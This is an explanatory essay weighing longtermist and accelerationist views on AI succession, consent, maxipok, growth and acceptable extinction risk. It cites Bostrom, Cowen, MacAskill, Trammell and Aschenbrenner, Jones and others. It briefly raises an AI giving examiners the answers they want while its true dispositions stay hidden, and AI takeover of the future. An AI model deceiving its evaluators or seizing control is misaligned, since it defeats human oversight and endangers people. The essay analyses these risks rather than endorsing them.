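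Christiano suggested that a good successor might be an AI that would have been generous to us if our positions had been reversed. Humans and such an AI would both do better under a general practice of generosity, because neither knows in advance which of them will hold the power. The idea is attractive, but it would be very hard to test an AI for this generosity, because one capable enough to succeed humanity could probably work out which answer its examiners wanted.

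Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made a slogan of "worthy successor", meaning an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

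Faggella wants the successor to be conscious and to keep discovering new kinds of value. Requiring consciousness is much stricter than anything in Sutton's four steps, and nobody can yet check whether a machine is conscious. A longtermist who accepted Faggella's aim would therefore have strong reason to wait. By Ord's figures, spending a thousand years finding out what makes a successor worthy would put only about one in every five million reachable galaxies out of range.

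A good successor would also gain very little by getting rid of people. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies contain about 2 × 10²¹ stars, if each galaxy has about 100 billion. Leaving one star to humans would reduce the successor's share of the universe by about as much as delaying its expansion by a ten-thousandth of a second. Shulman and Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) compares giving digital minds everything with giving them 99.99% and humans the rest. It concludes that the second is almost as good on the total view and far better for humans. So even the total view gives nobody a strong reason to want humans gone, although it does give a reason to let AIs have most of the universe.

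### Reasons for humans to remain

Some people may want more for humanity than a single star system set aside for it. In *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay from the LessWrong community, the author prefers a future in which "our actual descendants" spread over the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total welfare. The author thinks that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. The author would be very concerned about this, but considers the risk of an AI catastrophe low. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Bostrom and Ord have written.

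The essay considers the objection that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should be just as glad if a computer accurately simulated that process much faster and the products of the simulation then took over. The two cases seem alike if only the end result matters. They differ for someone who also cares about the line of parents and children that leads there, as most people do in their own families. A couple who lost their daughter would not be consoled to hear that a stranger had a daughter with better prospects.

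The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of partiality in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to manage the Earth and conclude that it would be better off without humans. Williams thought that if some humans accepted this reasoning and helped the aliens, others could properly resist and ask the helpers which side they were on. He didn't think that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe, because he denied that the universe has one. His argument challenges Sutton, who told Patel that people should step aside from being human and take the universe's point of view.

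One objection to Williams's argument is that people have used loyalty to their own group to excuse a great deal of cruelty, and that asking "which side are you on?" has ended many discussions that should have continued. He can reply that loyalty to humans permits self-defence without permitting people to torture animals or machines. That reply supports humanity's wish to survive much better than it supports a claim to own every galaxy.

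Humanity could also survive without remaining in charge. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, with luck, machines might keep people as pets. *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) introduces a talk in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's view that being free means nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. By the same standard, the humans in Banks's Culture are comfortable but not free, and Musk's ideal future would be a defeat for humanity.

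Many people would still choose rule by machines over extinction. Whether it would be as bad as Sparrow thinks probably depends on whether anything could hold the machines to their promises, as courts and elections sometimes hold governments to theirs.

### Consent, and the comparison with children

In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent machines and no humans. He disagreed, and added that "we could take a vote on that". No such vote has been held, and a few thousand researchers and executives are making decisions that could lead to succession and determine whether eight billion people live or die.

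Pollsters have mostly asked about related questions rather than succession itself. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. About 64% said that developers should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for the majority's position. Because the question concerned safety and control, someone could want to wait for proof of safety and still be happy for a benevolent AI to succeed humanity, though probably few people hold both views.

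Surveys of researchers reveal even less about succession. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It also asked them to assign probabilities to outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. Respondents could say how likely they thought replacement was, but anyone who would welcome it had no obvious place to say so. A useful survey would describe successors with good lives, say what happens to the humans, and ask people to choose.

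Sutton's main reply to the demand for consent is that humanity has never had this kind of control. Most people have no say over nuclear weapons, he told Patel, and children have always developed values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. The economist Robin Hanson makes the same case at length in "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children" (2023). Medieval Europeans would have hated much of what their descendants believe, but nobody thinks this gave them a right to prevent us from existing.

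Patel answered that being human, or being family, is not reason enough to hand over power. People would hesitate to do so if they knew that the next generation would be Nazis. Good parents don't dictate a child's career, but they try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm, and Patel wants developers to treat AI similarly. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents give their children a good education anyway.

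The comparison with children also leaves out much of what makes new generations tolerable. Parents die whether or not they have children. Each generation overlaps with the one before for decades, depends on it at first, and grows up with roughly the same needs for food, company and sleep. A thousand years spans about 40 generations, and people in each one can resist changes in human values. AI could make a larger change within a single lifetime. Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who wants to keep present values for ever, but much weaker against someone who wants the same gradual handover that earlier generations had.

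*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay, predicts that arguments like Sutton's will spread because they relieve distress. People who work on a technology that might kill everyone can feel better if they see the outcome as heroic or inevitable. People at AI companies therefore have good reason to be suspicious of their own enthusiasm, though a belief can be comforting and still be true.

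Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary is harder to meet than it sounds, because people could give up control without anyone forcing them. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another LessWrong essay, points out that humans could gradually lose power without any violation of their property rights. For example, a firm might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, a voter might follow an AI's advice because it is usually better, and a government might let AI draft its laws to save time. Each would agree to one small step without anyone having agreed to the overall loss of human control. To give people a real choice, governments would also have to ask them about that overall loss while they could still refuse it.

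## Maximising survival or maximising growth

Nobody can trace the effects of each action over a billion years, so longtermists and accelerationists have both proposed simple rules for choosing what to do now. Bostrom's rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, while accelerationists would maximise growth.

Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and meant it only for people trying to do good impartially, so it doesn't imply that parents should neglect their children. Its appeal is that it simplifies decisions. A foundation that followed it could rank a vaccine factory, a cancer charity and a campaign for free trade by how much each improves the chance that civilisation avoids existential catastrophe. The foundation could ignore how soon a good future arrives, how rich people become on the way, and even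 how good the future is, as long as civilisation keeps most of its potential.

In their 2022 notes, Jezos and bayeslord recommend following the "will of the universe" and hastening the "technocapital singularity", the point towards which they think markets and technology are heading. In practice, this means choosing whatever lets civilisation capture more free energy sooner. They set no limit on what people may do to one another along the way. A dead civilisation doesn't grow, so their rule also gives a reason to avoid extinction, but applying it requires knowing how much extra risk of disaster is worth taking for faster growth, and they don't say.

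### Cowen's growth rule

The economist Tyler Cowen defends a more careful rule in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. As he summarises it in Cato Unbound's *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), a society should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. His measure of wealth is broader than gross domestic product and includes leisure and the state of the environment. The rights are absolute, so a government may not torture innocent people even if this would make everyone richer in the long run.

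Cowen's main argument is that growth compounds. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been about as rich as Mexicans. Adding two percentage points to a country's growth rate makes it three times as rich after 55.5 years as it would otherwise have been. Like most longtermists, Cowen thinks that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, so he counts these later gains in full.

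In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asks Tyler Cowen why he would try to raise the growth rate instead of making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answers that the word "sustainable" covers both. He thinks growth and stability usually go together, since a poor country may be unable to defend itself and a stagnant one may be unable to pay for protection against asteroids. Earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had much more about existential risk, but he cut it because other authors had covered the subject.

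Cowen's rule is vague about what to do when growth and stability conflict. In Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), the economist Eli Dourado imagines an action with a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. On average it raises wealth by 50%, but Dourado expects Cowen would refuse it. One of Dourado's suggestions is to judge gambles that could end civilisation by their worst outcome and all others by their average. That would make Cowen's rule similar to maxipok, with growth deciding only between equally safe options. But a strict version of this test would rule out any project with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation, so Cowen also has to say how much growth would justify a given risk.

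### A faster start or a better course

Growth is less valuable over cosmic periods because it can't compound forever. Suppose that civilisation eventually reaches a ceiling and stays there for T years, until something external, such as the death of the stars, ends it. By the same reasoning as in Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay, reaching the ceiling d years sooner is worth as much as making every year there better by a fraction f when

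d = f × T

For a future of a billion years, an improvement of 0.1% is worth as much as arriving a million years early.

Even a very large rise in the growth rate has a small effect by this measure. A civilisation growing at 2% a year takes about 698 years to become a million times richer, and one growing at 4% takes about 352. If it can get no richer than that, doubling the growth rate brings it to the limit about 345 years sooner. That gain is worth about as much as making a billion-year future better by one part in three million.

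The head start might be worth nothing. If civilisation ends because of something it does, such as inventing a weapon it can't control, then doing everything sooner also brings the end sooner. People would go through the same history at earlier dates, without having any more of it. Ord made this point in a 2024 essay, "On the Value of Advancing Progress".

Cowen can accept all this because he doesn't expect a cosmic future. He told Wiblin that his most likely scenario was about 10 billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If civilisation lasts another thousand years, a head start of 345 years is worth about a third of everything to come. His rule therefore makes good sense over the period he has in mind, but much less for Verdon, who wants to fill the galaxy and so has far more reason to care about the direction civilisation takes than about how soon it gets there.

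Growth can also change civilisation's course. Cowen argues that richer societies tend to be kinder and more tolerant, and he mentions a paper in which a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity today. If some group locks in its values this century, it may matter a great deal whether democracies or dictatorships are richer at the time. But this is a reason to care which countries grow, since a policy that made every country grow faster by the same amount would leave their relative positions unchanged.

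### The case against maxipok

Maxipok also leaves out most changes of course. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this can make it harmful. They split the value of an action into two parts:

overall impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action, and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. A future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, because it comes from a change in the probability of catastrophe. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, because it comes from making a surviving civilisation better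 or worse.

In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this cause from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural variety, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, then Pb = 0.99, Px = 1, Kb = 100 and Kx = 95:

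- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The overall impact is −4, a loss of 4% of what a surviving civilisation would have been worth. Anyone following maxipok would still form the government, because they would count only the first line.

The result depends on the danger being brief. MacAskill and Assadi count only this century's risk, but a government able to remove that risk might go on removing it. If terrorists would otherwise have a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the next six centuries, civilisation would have a 94% chance of surviving all six. The world government would then be slightly better than doing nothing, even with the 5% loss. This doesn't justify maxipok, since its followers would form the government whether the danger was brief or lasting, without doing the calculation.

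### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be a good guide if every future that avoided catastrophe were worth about the same. Kx − Kb would then be close to zero for any action, and only the existential impact would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures cluster sharply around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can produce a future in between. Bostrom has accepted that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously in how good they are.

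Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would improve until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity, which pulls in anything that comes near enough. They object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. A subtler version of the idea holds that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with only a slight wish to do good might spend nearly all of an enormous fortune on it. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than anyone else. People who sincerely want to do good can also be mistaken about what is good, and might use their galaxies to build endless temples to a favourite god.

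Perhaps a near-best future is easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people living in peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond. Few people would give up that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of extinction, which suggests that it already has a good share of the value any future could have. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness stops at about one solar system's worth while badness keeps adding up, then even a tiny chance of a universe full of suffering makes survival worse than extinction in expectation. Such a view would support extinction more readily than maxipok.

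The last defence takes the opposite approach, claiming that the best possible use of resources is over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation that missed it would have achieved almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it seemed. There is some evidence for this idea in a survey where more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceptions such as brightness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Human experiences are poor evidence either way, because people didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible.

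Even if that claim is true, different groups may divide up space. If one group puts its share to the best use and the others don't, the value of the whole depends on the size of that group's share. With 30% of the galaxies, it would produce about 30% of the possible value, which is neither near zero nor near the maximum. A small change in how space is divided would then make a small change in the value of the future. This seems to be their best argument, and it works best if there are only a few groups. With millions of them, the differences might average out to much the same total whatever people did now.

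### Whether anything works better

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. He had broadly favoured maxipok but doubts he would ever have accepted the strict version that MacAskill and Assadi attack. They show that some actions could beat it, but not that people who pursue their alternatives would do better on average.

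Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy much more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that have predictable effects and lead away from the best futures would leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Such lock-ins are existential catastrophes by definition, so following maxipok already means trying to prevent them. A world government that reduced the value of the future by 5% would be an unusual case.

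People who disagree with each other may also find it easier to act on maxipok. The American and Chinese governments could both want to avoid an engineered pandemic even if they have opposite views about which values should spread through the galaxy. Many people will see a campaign to improve the values that get locked in as an attempt to take control of the future, and in some cases they would be right.

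Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, proposes that longtermists work instead on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. Some of the policies are modest, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties regularly or temporarily banning claims to land in space. These policies would keep choices open without requiring anyone to know which values are best, so they partly answer the worry about control.

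Cotton-Barratt's main complaint still stands, because a donor needs to know how much good a particular project would do. Greaves and MacAskill could at least guess what a billion dollars would achieve in AI safety, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a treaty on who owns the asteroids. For now, the paper gives longtermists a good reason to reject actions that improve survival but clearly harm the future, and a weaker reason to move their money.

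### From extinction to concentrated power

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that many longtermists now worry much more about a small group using AI to gain extreme power. She suggests that aligning AI now looks more promising, since today's systems understand human requests better than many people expected. AI has also advanced quickly but without a sudden leap, which gives ambitious people time to see what is coming but leaves governments little time to respond. And the American government now respects the separation of powers less than it did.

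Hutchinson isn't sure how much of the change these reasons justify. Concentrated power is easier to discuss with people who don't care about the distant future, and the struggle over OpenAI's board made it more vivid. She still suspects that most attempts to influence the distant future will have no lasting effect.

MacAskill replied that extinction, in the sense of Earth-originating life never spreading to the stars, is very unlikely. He put the chance of an event before 2100 causing this at under 1%, partly because an AI that took over would spread to the stars itself. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%.

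These figures don't show which problem is more important, because the events differ in size. A 1% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of an event that makes the future 2% worse are both expected losses of 1%. MacAskill's comparison therefore favours changes of course only if they are typically larger than about 2%, and if people can tell in advance which changes would be improvements. He accepts that uncertainty about whether people can tell lowers his figure, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

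He also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power as the top priority, followed by misaligned AI. Biological risks came fifth of nine, and the governance of space came last, even though the respondents care about the far future. They may expect whoever controls AI to decide how the universe is divided. The sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Resources have shifted less than opinion. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as preventing concentrated power.

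### Growing out of danger

So far, growth has looked like a rival to survival, but it might also be a means to it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner model a civilisation whose yearly risk of catastrophe depends on its level of technology. Their argument starts from two equations:

total risk X = yearly risk at each stage × years spent there, added up over all stages

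chance of surviving for ever = e^(−X)

If a civilisation spends 100 years at a stage where the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year, its chance of getting through is about 82%. If it develops twice as fast, it spends only 50 years there and the chance rises to about 90%. If it stays at that stage forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster progress may raise the risk in the next few years by bringing dangerous inventions forward, but still lower the total risk. So in this model, people who care mostly about the near future can have a reason to slow down, while longtermists have a reason to hurry.

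The danger in this example is what the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls a state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in a situation. Nuclear arsenals pose this kind of risk, since each year with them brings another chance of war. A transition risk comes from the change itself, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. Going faster doesn't avoid that change, and may leave less time to prepare for it.

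Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly risk proportional to s^ζ, where s is the speed of development and ζ (zeta) is a constant. Because a civilisation moving at speed s spends 1/s as long at each stage, its total transition risk is proportional to s^(ζ − 1). The table shows the chance of catastrophe for a danger with X = 0.2 at the present speed.

| Type of danger | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed |
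|---|---|---|---|
| State risk | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| Transition risk, ζ = 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Transition risk, ζ = 2 | 10% | 18% | 33% |

A civilisation that faces both types of danger has a safest speed somewhere in the middle. For a rough illustration, treat Ord's one-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics as a state risk and his one-in-10 risk from AI as a transition risk with ζ = 2. The total is then about

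0.033 / s + 0.1 × s

which is lowest when s is about 0.58, or a little over half the present speed. If ζ is 1, the AI risk stays the same at any speed and going faster is always safer. Nobody has measured ζ. It is probably above 1 if researchers need to study one AI system before they can make the next one safe, because faster development gives them less time to learn.

The paper's December 2025 version reaches a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate can be finite but remains positive as long as there is any state risk. They add in their abstract that this rate "may easily be high". Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, recommended the paper in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). The paper provides a formal argument for his view that growth and stability usually go together.

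### What the model needs from governments

Growth can also lower risk because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued earlier. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as air pollution has in many rich countries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research as a sign that societies shift towards safety.

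This only works if governments respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is A × x, where A = (1 + t)^k is the level of technology after t years and x = (1 + t)^(−2) measures how much danger remains under the policy. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If k is 1.5, technology advances too fast for the policy to keep the total risk finite, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

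They list what someone would have to believe before preferring faster AI on these grounds:

- AI will speed up technology across the board.
- Most of the danger is state risk, or transition risk that rises little faster than in proportion to speed.
- Policymakers will make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

The hardest condition to accept is the last, that policymakers act sensibly on the concerns they have, even if they care little about the distant future. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and that this fear doesn't go away as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI with fixed values that takes over decisions before anyone understands a risk may never do enough to reduce that risk. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper also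 allowed that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes less productive.

The model is still a serious challenge to longtermists who assume that slower is safer, because a world that stopped developing technology would still face nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. But it supports accelerationists less than they might want, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. It also depends on governments responding well to danger, which many accelerationists think they are incapable of doing.

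### Buterin's middle way

With d/acc, Buterin proposes speeding up particular technologies instead of setting one speed for all of them. He introduced it in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", where the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. The defences he wants to speed up include vaccines, air filters that stop infections and software that is hard to hack. He prefers tools that people can use without trusting a central authority, because he fears such an authority, as the accelerationists do. In the model, d/acc would lower the yearly risk at each stage without anyone having to work out the best speed.

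The rule of developing protective technologies first is easier to apply than maxipok, since a donor can tell that an air filter is protective without estimating the odds of survival over a billion years. Unlike the e/acc rule, it gives people a reason to fund the filter before a more profitable invention that makes viruses easier to design. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that even a few years' lead for safer technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

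However, many important technologies can help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software helps the owners to fix them and criminals to exploit them, so the result depends on who gets it first. Defences may also fail against an AI much more capable than the people who built the defences. To address that risk, Buterin suggested in a January 2025 follow-up that if milder measures such as liability rules weren't enough, governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

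## How much risk of catastrophe each side accepts

A pause of a year or two, like the one Buterin would hold in reserve, barely matters on a cosmic scale but matters a great deal to people who would die during it. How much extra risk someone should accept to avoid a delay therefore depends on whose future they count and how long they expect it to last. By Bostrom's 2003 method of weighing risk against delay, getting AI ten years sooner in a billion-year future is worth an extra risk of catastrophe of at most one in 100 million.

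| What counts | Extra risk worth accepting for AI ten years sooner |
|---|---|
| Total welfare over a billion years | 1 in 100 million |
| Total welfare over a thousand years | 1 in 100 |
| Total welfare, discounted at 1% a year | About 1 in 10 |
| The lives of people alive today, if AI would end all deaths | About 1 in 13 |
| Energy use over a billion years | 1 in 100 million if growth stops; any risk at all if machines replace humanity and keep expanding |

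The figure for people alive today is based on 60 million deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths in a population of eight billion.

If energy use were the only measure, a pandemic that ended civilisation would be as bad as it is on the total view, but an AI that killed everyone and went on to build Dyson spheres would be no loss. Someone who used only this measure would therefore accept any risk of such an AI for an earlier start. Verdon has admitted that he values other things as well, so his limit on risk has to come from something other than the Kardashev scale.

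People who hold the total view can also accept more risk if they expect the machines to live well. If the machines' civilisation would be worth half as much as humanity's, a takeover would lose only half the value, and the threshold would double to one in 50 million.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks what would be best for people who already exist, leaving out the cosmic future. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

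His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

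(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the success of anti-ageing medicine. If people would have only 60 years left after a successful launch, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would rise to 67%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In his model, the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

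(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
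| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

(A yearly fall of 10% here means from 50% to 45%, not to 40%.) When research makes little progress, in the model it is best to launch even at a very high risk, because waiting achieves so little. When research is fast, the wait is short because the danger soon passes.

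These waits are too short because Bostrom calculates the annual death rate, m₀, by dividing one by the 40 years people have left. That gives 2.5%, or about 200 million deaths a year. Elsewhere in the paper, he says 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than his rate implies. With a realistic death rate, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months.

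Discounting future years also makes people more cautious, because it shrinks the value of living for centuries. At Bostrom's 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, it rises to about 72%. He also allows for people who value a tenth extra century less than the first. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, and those who would refuse should wait longer to launch.

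Bostrom bases his practical advice on a model in which the speed of safety research varies over time. Before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have one, he expects safety research to progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. In this model, the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

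That advice is risky if nobody can pause before launch. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom puts such leads at a few months, and a rival that catches up can launch first. A government could impose a longer pause, but he warns that it might then push the work into the military or never end the pause. Developers who move quickly, as he advises, and then find they can't pause would face the danger without most of the safety research.

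### Objections to Bostrom's model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it striking that Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, counts only people alive today. Bostrom says he is leaving other perspectives for later work. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the later work might come too late.

He also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but largely ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and would not risk its extinction to live longer. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all, which is a serious omission because his argument relies on an analogy with surgery, and surgeons need the patient's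 consent.

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could stand for the share of people who die. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

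Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable", since it shows only that life expectancy would rise under certain assumptions and leaves out how the benefits are shared. He added that killing people by lottery may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but saw it as one part of a more plausible position.

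This is a fair account of the simple model. But he also writes in his abstract that in the more elaborate models "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers have some reason to take the paper as advice. His 2003 argument also still applies. Someone who gives even a small weight to the billion-year future will find that it overwhelms the interests of the living, unless they limit how much the larger number can count.

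### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Accelerationists usually promise both more wealth and longer lives, but the economist Charles Jones considers these benefits separately. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it.

People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, a ratio of about six. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, the ratio reaches ten only when income has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is

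1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

If extra income loses its appeal faster, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all.

Jones then considers a single gamble when AI arrives, and calculates the greatest risk of extinction worth taking.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth, and half as many deaths each year |
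|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk, because there is a limit to how much better it can make a life. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk. Andreessen's complaint that slow progress causes deaths is therefore a much better argument for taking risks than his promise of abundance, but it supports faster AI only if the AI leads to cures.

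In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. But the model compares using AI once with never using it. A longtermist who could have the same cures a century later, at a lower risk, would wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the danger can still be reduced. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, some pauses are worthwhile after all.

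### Stated odds and policies

People's public estimates of the danger vary far more than most of these thresholds.

| Who, and when | Odds of catastrophe from AI | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Verdon, 2023 | "Zero or near zero" | Markets to deal with any danger |
| Andreessen, 2023 | No figure; he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" | Companies free to build as fast as they can |
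| Musk, 2024 | 10 to 20% | A six-month pause in 2023; a slower pace in 2026 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | A slower pace, but no general pause |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Almost certain | A global ban |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Under 1% by 2100, not counting takeovers by an AI that spreads to the stars | Policies that keep future choices open |

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, and Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. The odds are hard to compare because the speakers mean different things by catastrophe. MacAskill's figure, for example, would be higher if he counted AI takeover. In 2019 he put existential risk from all causes this century at under 1%, down from an earlier estimate of about 20%.

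Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to cover research into better algorithms as well as large data centres. Bostrom points out that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might work out how to build it safely.

Verdon's "near zero" would not be low enough for someone with the total view. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-in-a-thousand risk is 100,000 times the most that view would accept to get AI ten years sooner. Verdon could favor haste on that view only if he believed that the danger was extremely small or that waiting would not reduce it. He could defend the second claim by arguing that companies learn to make AI safe by selling it.

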